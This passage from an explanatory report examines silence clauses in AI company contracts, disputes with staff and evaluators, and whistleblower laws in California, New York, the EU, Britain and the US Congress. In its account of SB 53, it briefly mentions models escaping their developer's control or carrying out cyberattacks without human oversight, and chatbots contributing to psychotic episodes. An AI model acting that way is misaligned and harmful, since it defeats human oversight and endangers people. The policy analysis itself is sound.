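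Researchers could test silence clauses directly by hiring people for a short online job, letting them come across evidence that the employer's product was unsafe, and then asking them to complete a safety questionnaire from an outside body. Their contracts would contain no silence clause, a void one, or a void one with either a general or a specific saving sentence. If 20% of people with the void clause and 30% of those without it reported the problem, about 290 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Because the study would involve deceiving participants, the researchers would need ethical approval and would have to explain the deception afterwards.

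### What staff at AI companies say

Even a void clause may have more effect on AI company staff than on the people in these experiments, because the staff have more to lose in a dispute with their employer. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% in equity. They also note that foreign employees can lose their visas if they are dismissed. Telling employees that a clause is void would not remove either risk, though highly paid staff can afford legal advice.

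Little good survey evidence exists on whether these employees know their rights. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, has interviewed current and former staff. Its *Call on AI companies* (2025) reports that many "don't know, understand, or trust" their company's internal reporting system. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using them.

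AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so "many" could mean most of a large group or several people in a small one. People who contact a whistleblower organisation are also more likely than their colleagues to distrust their employer. Still, ignorance of the rules would not be surprising, since five of the six companies AIWI examined had not made their whistleblowing policies public when it published these findings. OpenAI had, but according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, its reporting channels ran through the legal team that would also defend the company, which gives staff a reason for distrust.

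AIWI has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and channels for raising concerns. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for. AIWI plans to check that respondents are genuine through its recruitment methods, questions that only insiders could easily answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. AIWI appears not to have published results by early December 2026.

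The survey should improve on the interviews, but its respondents will still choose whether to take part. Worried employees may be more eager to answer, while the most frightened may not trust any promise of anonymity. If many people leave out their employer's name, AIWI will not be able to tell whether a problem is widespread or limited to one company.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. An agency's own survey is a weak source for a number this high, and "AI workers" could include many people outside frontier developers.

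The reasons are more informative than the headline figure. An NDA rarely prevents employees from raising concerns in a company meeting, so silence there probably has little to do with confidentiality clauses. If the answers are even roughly representative, many staff would keep quiet about some concerns even if their contracts were perfectly drafted. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nobody will act on a report.

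Some AI company staff say their contracts stop them from speaking out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). More recently, DeepMind staff in London have expressed frustration at legally binding limits on what they may say (Wilkins 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). This testimony comes from people who chose to complain, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It also leaves open whether the clauses they feared were enforceable.

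## Cases at technology companies and AI developers

Companies have reacted very differently in a few well-documented disputes with staff who say their contracts silence them. Meta took a former employee to arbitration and won an order. OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clause within a week of the first news report about it, and Google has said it will not use its own clause against former employees.

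### Meta and *Careless People*

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. She then signed a separation agreement whose nondisparagement clause set damages at $50,000 for each material violation. In March 2025 a Macmillan imprint published her memoir, *Careless People*, which described Facebook's efforts to enter China and accused a senior executive of sexual harassment. Meta said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time had found her harassment allegations misleading.

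Meta took Wynn-Williams to private arbitration. On 12 March, the day after her book came out, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta would probably win its contract claim. The arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, make no more disparaging statements, and do what she could to prevent further distribution. The arbitrator did not decide whether anything in the book was true.

The arbitrator had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement and kept selling the book. The book sold about 60,000 copies in the United States in its first week, probably helped by news of the order. But the author could not give interviews, so she could not answer questions, correct mistakes or add detail, while Meta remained free to dispute her account in public.

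In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She said Meta had helped the Chinese government with censorship tools, and had identified when teenagers felt worthless so that advertisers could target them. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality". The claim about teenagers is the closest this case comes to a warning of danger, but it was not entirely new. In 2017 an Australian newspaper had reported on a leaked company document about the subject, and Facebook had replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

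The British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams was on the verge of bankruptcy. Meta said she had not yet had to make any payments under the agreement. How much she could owe is hard to estimate, because it depends on what counts as one violation. She would owe $50,000 if an arbitrator treated the whole book as a single violation, but $2 million if the arbitrator counted 40 separate statements. Someone deciding whether to speak would have to take the larger figure seriously.

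This case is harder for critics of silence clauses than it may look, because Wynn-Williams signed after the events she later described and so knew roughly what she was giving up. The Speak Out Act would probably not help with the harassment allegations, since she had raised them before she signed. She could still use official channels, and the *Washington Post* reported that she had filed a complaint with the SEC in 2024. The agency's rule against impeding reports protects that complaint but not a memoir, and teenagers and their parents are unlikely to read an SEC complaint.

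### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI's clause relied on the threat of losing equity. The company paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. These units vested gradually, meaning that employees earned them over time. The paperwork required people who left to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release is usually a promise not to sue, so a new employee had little reason to expect it to contain anything more.

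The release that departing employees received also contained a nondisparagement clause with no end date and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself, so someone who signed could not criticise OpenAI or explain why they were not criticising it. Kelsey Piper reported these terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024. In a second article, Piper reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign, and that the company could also bar former employees from the occasional sales in which staff turned their units into cash. Because there was no open market for the units, a former employee barred from these sales could keep their units and never get any money for them.

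Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign. According to the *New York Times*, his units were worth about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Those figures imply that losing the units would have left the family with about $300,000. Few people would accept such a loss to keep the right to criticise a former employer, and Kokotajlo did not yet have a particular disclosure planned that could justify it.

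In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. His refusal to sign made this disclosure easier, because if he had signed, he would have risked his equity by making it. Microsoft first denied the account, then confirmed it after the article appeared. The disclosure showed outsiders that a safety procedure the two companies had set up did not always work. Skipping the board probably broke no law, so a whistleblower statute limited to illegal conduct would not have covered the disclosure.

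OpenAI reversed course the day after Piper's first article, when chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the relevant powers and bore Altman's signature. The signature means that nobody had hidden the terms from him, but it does not prove that he knew about them, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

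On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their nondisparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June it said that former employees could take part in sales of units on the same terms as current staff. OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's units may well be true. A company never has to carry out such a threat if nearly everybody signs, so the lack of cancellations is weak evidence about how well the threat worked.

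### The complaint to the SEC

The confidentiality terms caused a separate dispute. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC chair about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and that the nondisparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC.

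The agency had already penalised other companies for each of these practices, including KBR for requiring permission and Monolith for award waivers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit process. The D. E. Shaw case suggests that a policy is a weak answer to a complaint about contracts.

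Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had passed the whistleblowers' letter to the *Post*, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. Grassley asked for OpenAI's current agreements and for information about employees who had asked to make disclosures to federal authorities. Around the same time, Altman said publicly that the company had voided the nondisparagement terms for current as well as former staff.

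The SEC does not appear to have announced any case against OpenAI over these agreements by early December 2026. That does not mean it found nothing wrong, because the agency rarely explains why it has not brought a case and may have given OpenAI credit for fixing the terms. It could also still be investigating, though more than two years have passed.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and Anthropic's reply

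The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tried to turn the OpenAI episode into a standard for the whole industry. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce or make agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
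- to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last commitment goes much further than the others. A company could accept the first three and still sue an employee who gave a journalist an internal test report. The fourth would rule out that lawsuit if the employee had already tried the other channels and they had failed. The letter did not say who would decide whether a channel had failed. An employee might think a company had ignored a warning when it had investigated and disagreed.

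The signatories also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Four of these were current OpenAI employees. OpenAI had not yet asked them to sign the exit agreement and had just promised not to take away their vested equity, so they probably withheld their names more to protect their jobs and their standing with colleagues. The other two were former OpenAI employees. The company had released them from their nondisparagement terms less than two weeks earlier, unless those terms were mutual. They may not have trusted the release, or may have had reasons unrelated to OpenAI's contracts.

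Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and has a reputation for caution, had also included nondisparagement terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, after a post on the forum LessWrong raised the subject. McCandlish said the company had been removing the terms since June, and conceded that some agreements had not made clear whether people could reveal that they had signed one. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

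Anthropic put a version of this promise into its safety policy in October 2024. The policy required any remaining nondisparagement clause to let people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause existed. The second condition is useful because outsiders can then ask former staff whether they are free to speak. Without it, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed such a clause.

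Anthropic's promise was narrower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it protected safety concerns but not criticism in general. An employee who thought the company treated its customers badly or lobbied dishonestly might have had to argue that this was a safety matter. But OpenAI's release had an exception for mutual promises, and outsiders could not easily tell how many people that exception covered.

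### Lifelong terms at Google DeepMind

Two years later, a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory headquartered in London. Sofia Liguori joined as a research engineer in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She came to oppose Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google's April 2026 classified AI agreement with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday.

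Liguori had first tried to object internally, where she met obstacles that did not depend on a nondisparagement clause. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting. She said that when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" in internal channels, the posts were removed for breaking a policy against aggressive language. More than 600 employees, including Liguori, unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal.

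Liguori resigned on 20 October 2026 and spoke publicly, although her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. She told the BBC that she had decided to disregard the restriction, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Breese writes that Liguori had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but saw a lawsuit from Google as a different kind of risk. No report mentions a fixed penalty or a threat to equity.

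Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reports that after her departure, employees checked what they had signed and found similar lifetime clauses. The caption to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) attributes these checks to the resignations of two researchers in October over military work. Some of these employees had evidently not known or had forgotten what they had promised, like many of the freelance recruiters in the noncompete experiment.

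The *Washington Post* published the main account on 3 November. It had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and Wilkins reports that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The size of that discussion is a sign of real discontent, but it doesn't measure how many people have something to disclose. Radar Digital notes that nobody has disclosed how many DeepMind employees the lifetime restriction covers.

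Google told UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving, and it changed the contracts of new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson who told the *Post* that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Staff asked Google to remove the wording from existing contracts too, because they did not want to depend on an executive's assurance.

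The three developers released people in different ways:

| Company | People who had already signed | Later contracts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | Wrote to former staff releasing them, unless the promise was mutual | Removed nondisparagement from standard exit papers |
| Anthropic (2024) | Promised not to enforce the terms against safety concerns | Any remaining clause must allow safety concerns |
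| Google DeepMind, UK (2026) | Told staff it would not enforce the clause after they left, but kept the wording | No ban on criticism after employment ends |

Google's approach leaves the most uncertainty. An engineer who leaves in 2030 may remember the contract but not the announcement, and different executives may be in charge by then. The change for new hires also seems to remove only the part of the ban that applied after employment. Current staff would still be unable to criticise the company publicly, and everyone would still have a separate duty to keep confidential information secret. UK law may make the clause void for some warnings, as the next section discusses, but few employees would want to test this in court.

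One DeepMind employee told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate. That is possible, but a company can also keep an old template for years because no one has checked it, as Foot Locker did. The motive matters less now that staff have asked Google to change the old contracts. Google would lose little by removing the wording if it does not intend to use it.

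Liguori's case is mainly about the freedom to criticise and only partly about hidden hazards. She worked on electricity grids, and newspapers had already covered the contracts she opposed. She added an insider's judgement and an account of how managers had responded to objections. These can be valuable to the public, but they involved no trade secret or test result.

Other researchers left DeepMind in 2026 and criticised it or warned about AI in public. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned and described serious risks from advanced systems. In *why i left google deepmind*, another former researcher describes sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, before the Pentagon deal. The researcher writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, but that it then did. Neither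 account makes clear whether its researchers had signed the lifetime clause, so they may have spoken out despite signing it, or it may have covered only some of the staff.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). Nondisparagement was not the issue in this dispute, the company's most recent with its safety staff.

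The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

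Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. Without that information, the dispute is poor evidence of whether OpenAI punished a warning.

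In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which led to a similar dispute about what counted as confidential and why the company had acted. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had also complained about a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI said that raising those security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

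A law against nondisparagement clauses would do little in disputes like these, because OpenAI could dismiss staff under its confidentiality policy without showing that anyone had criticised it or going to court first. For current staff, the threat of dismissal is more immediate than that of a lawsuit. It also affects people who never intend to speak publicly, because an employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

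### Agreements with outside evaluators

Evaluators have their own contracts with developers. A developer typically gives an organisation such as METR access to a model before release, sometimes with internal information about how the model works, and the evaluator, like a new employee, signs an NDA before it knows what it will find. The two sides may also agree that the developer can check the report for confidential material before publication.

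Protecting trade secrets and avoiding helping attackers are good reasons for secrecy here too. Without an NDA, most developers would probably share less with evaluators, and an evaluator that sees only the public product may miss problems that internal records would reveal.

A developer's terms can let it do more than check a report for secrets. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required "review and approval" of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said this was not true of the other reports on its website. Kasenda and colleagues tried to draw the same distinction between review and approval in drug trial contracts.

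METR's disclosure lets readers take the restriction into account, whereas most of the drug trial papers did not disclose such restrictions. But readers still cannot know what an unrestricted report would have contained. They would learn more if the evaluator could also state whether the developer had removed anything, and whether the missing material would change the conclusions.

Some contracts prevent an evaluator from disclosing who funds it. OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding, or OpenAI's access to much of the problem set, until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to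 be open with them. This case involved a mathematics test, but a similar term in a contract for a safety evaluation would keep readers from judging how independent the tester was.

Researchers without an access agreement use the public version of a model under its terms of service, which often forbid the probing that safety testing requires. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the risk of losing an account or facing legal action discourages this testing. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws.

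Developers rarely need to sue an evaluator that has signed an agreement, because they can decline to give it their next model. Suppose an evaluator gets most of its early access from three companies and publishes a report that one of them considers unfair. If that company withdraws access, the evaluator loses perhaps a third of its most valuable work, and no one has broken a contract. Evaluators therefore have a reason to be careful about tone, and possibly about substance, even when the agreement lets them publish anything.

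### Contracts, jobs and money

The documents clearly show that these clauses existed. There is also good evidence that at least some people felt bound by them. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth to avoid signing, which would make little sense if he thought he could sign and then ignore the promise. Liguori feared a lawsuit, and DeepMind staff asked for a change in wording that would be pointless if nobody cared about the wording.

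Nobody can count the warnings that people withheld, and OpenAI does not appear to have published even how many people signed its exit agreement. The release of May 2024 allowed former staff who had kept quiet to talk, so it might have offered a rough test of whether the agreement had suppressed warnings. The "Right to Warn" letter followed within two weeks, and five former OpenAI employees signed it by name. But the news reports that forced the release also drew attention to the subject and made it easier for critics to find each other, so the letter might have appeared without the release.

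Equity also discourages some warnings, even when no contract clause restricts them. Suppose an employee holds $1.7 million in company units, as Kokotajlo did, and believes that a public warning would reduce the company's value by 5%. The employee would expect to lose $85,000 by speaking, even if the contract expressly allowed it. Most warnings would probably affect the price much less, but one serious enough to delay a major product might affect it more. The employee's colleagues, some of them probably friends, would lose money too.

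Loyalty can also delay public disclosure. Several people in these cases tried for months to change the company from inside, and spoke publicly only after they had given up. Liguori said she had stayed because she saw value in fighting from within. A clause may have had little to do with her silence during that time, so removing it earlier might not have led her to speak sooner.

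## What whistleblower laws for AI say about contracts

A whistleblower law can deal with a silence clause in two ways. It can provide that nobody may sign away the right to report, so the company cannot enforce the clause, or it can forbid the company to write the clause at all. California's law on frontier AI forbids companies to write such clauses, but only for some employees. The main federal proposals would instead stop employees from signing away the right to report, and Congress does not appear to have passed any of them by early December 2026.

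### Defeating a clause or forbidding it

Suppose that every employee of an AI developer has promised not to share confidential information with anyone, and that ten of them know a new model is dangerous. Under a no-waiver rule, a protected report stays protected despite this promise. If one of the ten reports the danger to a regulator and the company retaliates, that employee should win in court. But the company did nothing unlawful by writing the clause, and it owes nothing to the other nine, who read their contracts and kept quiet.

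If the law bans the clause itself, the company had already broken the law 1,000 times before anyone discovered the danger. An agency that sees the contract can act without finding anyone who stayed silent because of it, as the SEC did with Acadia and Foot Locker.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out that a no-waiver rule mainly helps people who know their rights and are willing to take a risk. The lease and noncompete experiments suggest that many people do not know their rights or are not willing to take the risk. But a ban needs an enforcer and a large enough penalty, or companies may ignore it.

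### California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

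These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken the law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
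- escape the control of its developer or user

A model that could help someone release a nerve agent in a crowded station would qualify. A model that might kill 40 people would not, nor would one that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid, however great the damage. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes. Even if hundreds of people died, the deaths would probably not happen in a single incident, so the chatbots would probably not qualify either.

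The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", so employees need not wait for the harm or show that it will probably happen. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects safety warnings only after someone has been hurt. That reading seems to rest on the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps decide which employees the law covers but does not limit what they may report.

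SB 53 also created new legal duties, and any employee can report a breach of them under California's older whistleblower statute. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises a test in its framework and then skips it, an employee can report a violation of law without proving any danger. But the company writes the framework, so it can limit such reports by promising less.

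Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to the public.

SB 53's ban on contracts applies only to terms that "prevent" a report, while the SEC's rule covers anything that "impedes" one. An NDA with no exception for reports probably prevents them. A duty to tell the company before contacting an agency might only make reporting more frightening, so a court could decide that SB 53 allows it. The older statute forbids rules and policies that prevent reports of lawbreaking but does not mention contracts. SB 53 does cover contracts, but only for covered employees.

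The penalties are weak. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to its publication, incident-reporting and safety-framework duties, not to its ban on contracts that restrict whistleblowing. According to LawAI, the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every eleven minutes.

The court remedies may be more useful. A covered employee can ask for an injunction, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees. An injunction stays in force during an appeal. The wording seems to let an employee challenge a clause before reporting anything, although doing so would reveal their name to the company. If the company punishes someone for a report, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

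Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting workplace notices or by sending a written notice each year that employees acknowledge. This duty may help employees more than the fine does, given how much a specific explanation helped tenants in the lease experiments.

The law does not specifically mention companies threatening to take back equity, though doing so to punish a report would presumably count as retaliation. Under one provision, a loss in the value of equity is not a loss of property. The Public Press takes this to limit what a whistleblower can recover, but the provision more likely means that a fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

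### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people and narrowed the dangers that the rest could report. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's overall narrowing as a response to opponents' concerns. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details.

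Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger met the threshold. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said protecting too many people would increase the number who used the law unfairly, and that developers were worried about their trade secrets.

The worry about secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors, because the law protects only reports made through confidential channels. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets before passing reports on. Covering contractors would probably produce more mistaken reports to review. But contractors often do safety testing, and an expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended in June 2025 that the law cover them.

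### New York

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets safety duties for frontier developers but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. That statute protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough.

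Whistleblowers may report to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in cases such as imminent danger. An employer that retaliates can owe lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

Section 740 has no rule about confidentiality agreements. A whistleblower whose employer sued over an NDA would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, or that public policy made the clause unenforceable, as Loralynn Halferty did. New York protects a much wider range of warnings than California, but leaves people less certain whether the agreements they signed can be enforced.

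### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, shareholders, and people who work for a company's suppliers. Since 2 August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. People who used it in the first eight months could not count on the directive's protection.

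Nobody can waive the directive's protections by agreement. People are not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to think their report was necessary to reveal a breach. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to. National law determines whether a broad NDA alone counts as hindering, so this last rule may or may not work like the SEC's.

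The directive also protects public disclosure when official channels have failed to act, or when the whistleblower reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

The main limit of the EU Whistleblower Directive is that a report must concern a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while technically complying with it. This limit matters less for frontier AI than it might seem, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A developer that leaves a serious danger unaddressed may well breach that duty, even though it breaks no American law. But an American employee with an American contract could not count on a US court to apply the directive.

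### Britain's section 43J

British law has long protected some warnings about dangers that break no law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers can report that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered" if they reasonably believe that this is true and that the report is in the public interest. Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent such a report.

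The lifelong ban on criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts is therefore partly void. An engineer who reasonably believes that a model is likely to endanger people can tell a manager, even if the contract forbids it. The rest of the ban may remain valid because the statute protects disclosures of information. It would not cover a former employee whose only criticism is that Google should not work with the Pentagon.

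The word "likely" could also be a problem. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a likely breach of a legal duty, an employment appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. An engineer who sees a 5% chance of a disaster might fail that test. The engineer could reply that people exposed to a 5% chance of death are already in danger, whether or not anyone dies. That seems the better reading for safety warnings, but few people would want to be the first to test it in court.

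Workers qualify for protection most easily when they report to their employer. They can also report to a regulator on an official list, but the list does not appear to include one responsible for frontier AI. To be protected when they go to a journalist, they must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must generally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. These conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures.

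A worker who suffers retaliation can win uncapped compensation, but an employer faces no fine for putting a void clause in a contract. Google could therefore keep such clauses in old contracts without penalty.

### The federal proposals

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any employer who report breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". It would cover reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress, but not to the public.

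Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company that had held two meetings about the danger and ordered another test could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the report was therefore unprotected. The employee would need only a reasonable belief, but might not know what managers had done.

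S.1792's only rule on contracts is that they cannot waive the rights the bill gives employees. Sen. Grassley's office argues for the bill partly on the ground that restrictive NDAs discourage AI staff from speaking up, but the bill would still let companies write them. The rule would also prevent companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. It probably would not stop a company from starting its own arbitration over a breach of contract, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, though the employee could argue that the company's claim was retaliation.

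An employee who won their case would get their job back, double back pay and compensation. Courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested equity. If half of an engineer's pay is in equity and a court counts only the cash, double back pay would equal what the engineer would have earned in total. The company would pay no separate fine.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin also proposes protecting reports that a company ignored its own safety procedures. SB 53 already does much of this by binding companies to the safety frameworks they publish.

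In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, but filing an amendment does not guarantee one. The Congressional Record (2026) lists at least 90 amendments to the same bill on 24 June alone. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

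The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Section 113 copies much of S.1792, including the no-waiver rule, but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law.

The draft may still protect warnings about dangers that break no law, because it also covers disclosures described in two paragraphs of the statute for federal employees, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that wording to private companies, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only violations of federal AI law. Another paragraph of the same statute forbids agencies to use NDAs without a statement preserving the right to report, but the draft does not refer to it.

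The draft could also weaken California's rules. Section 121 would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws of general application. New York's section 740 and California's older whistleblower statute should therefore survive. SB 53's safety duties probably would not, although the draft contains similar federal ones. SB 53's ban on silence clauses is harder to classify, because it regulates employment but applies only to frontier developers. If a court held that section 121 blocked the ban, covered employees would be left with a federal rule that doesn't prohibit silence clauses but makes them unenforceable after they are signed.

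The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not appear to address staff contracts. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that six companies committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still cover staff contracts. The outside auditors will probably have to sign NDAs too.

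### An outside evaluator

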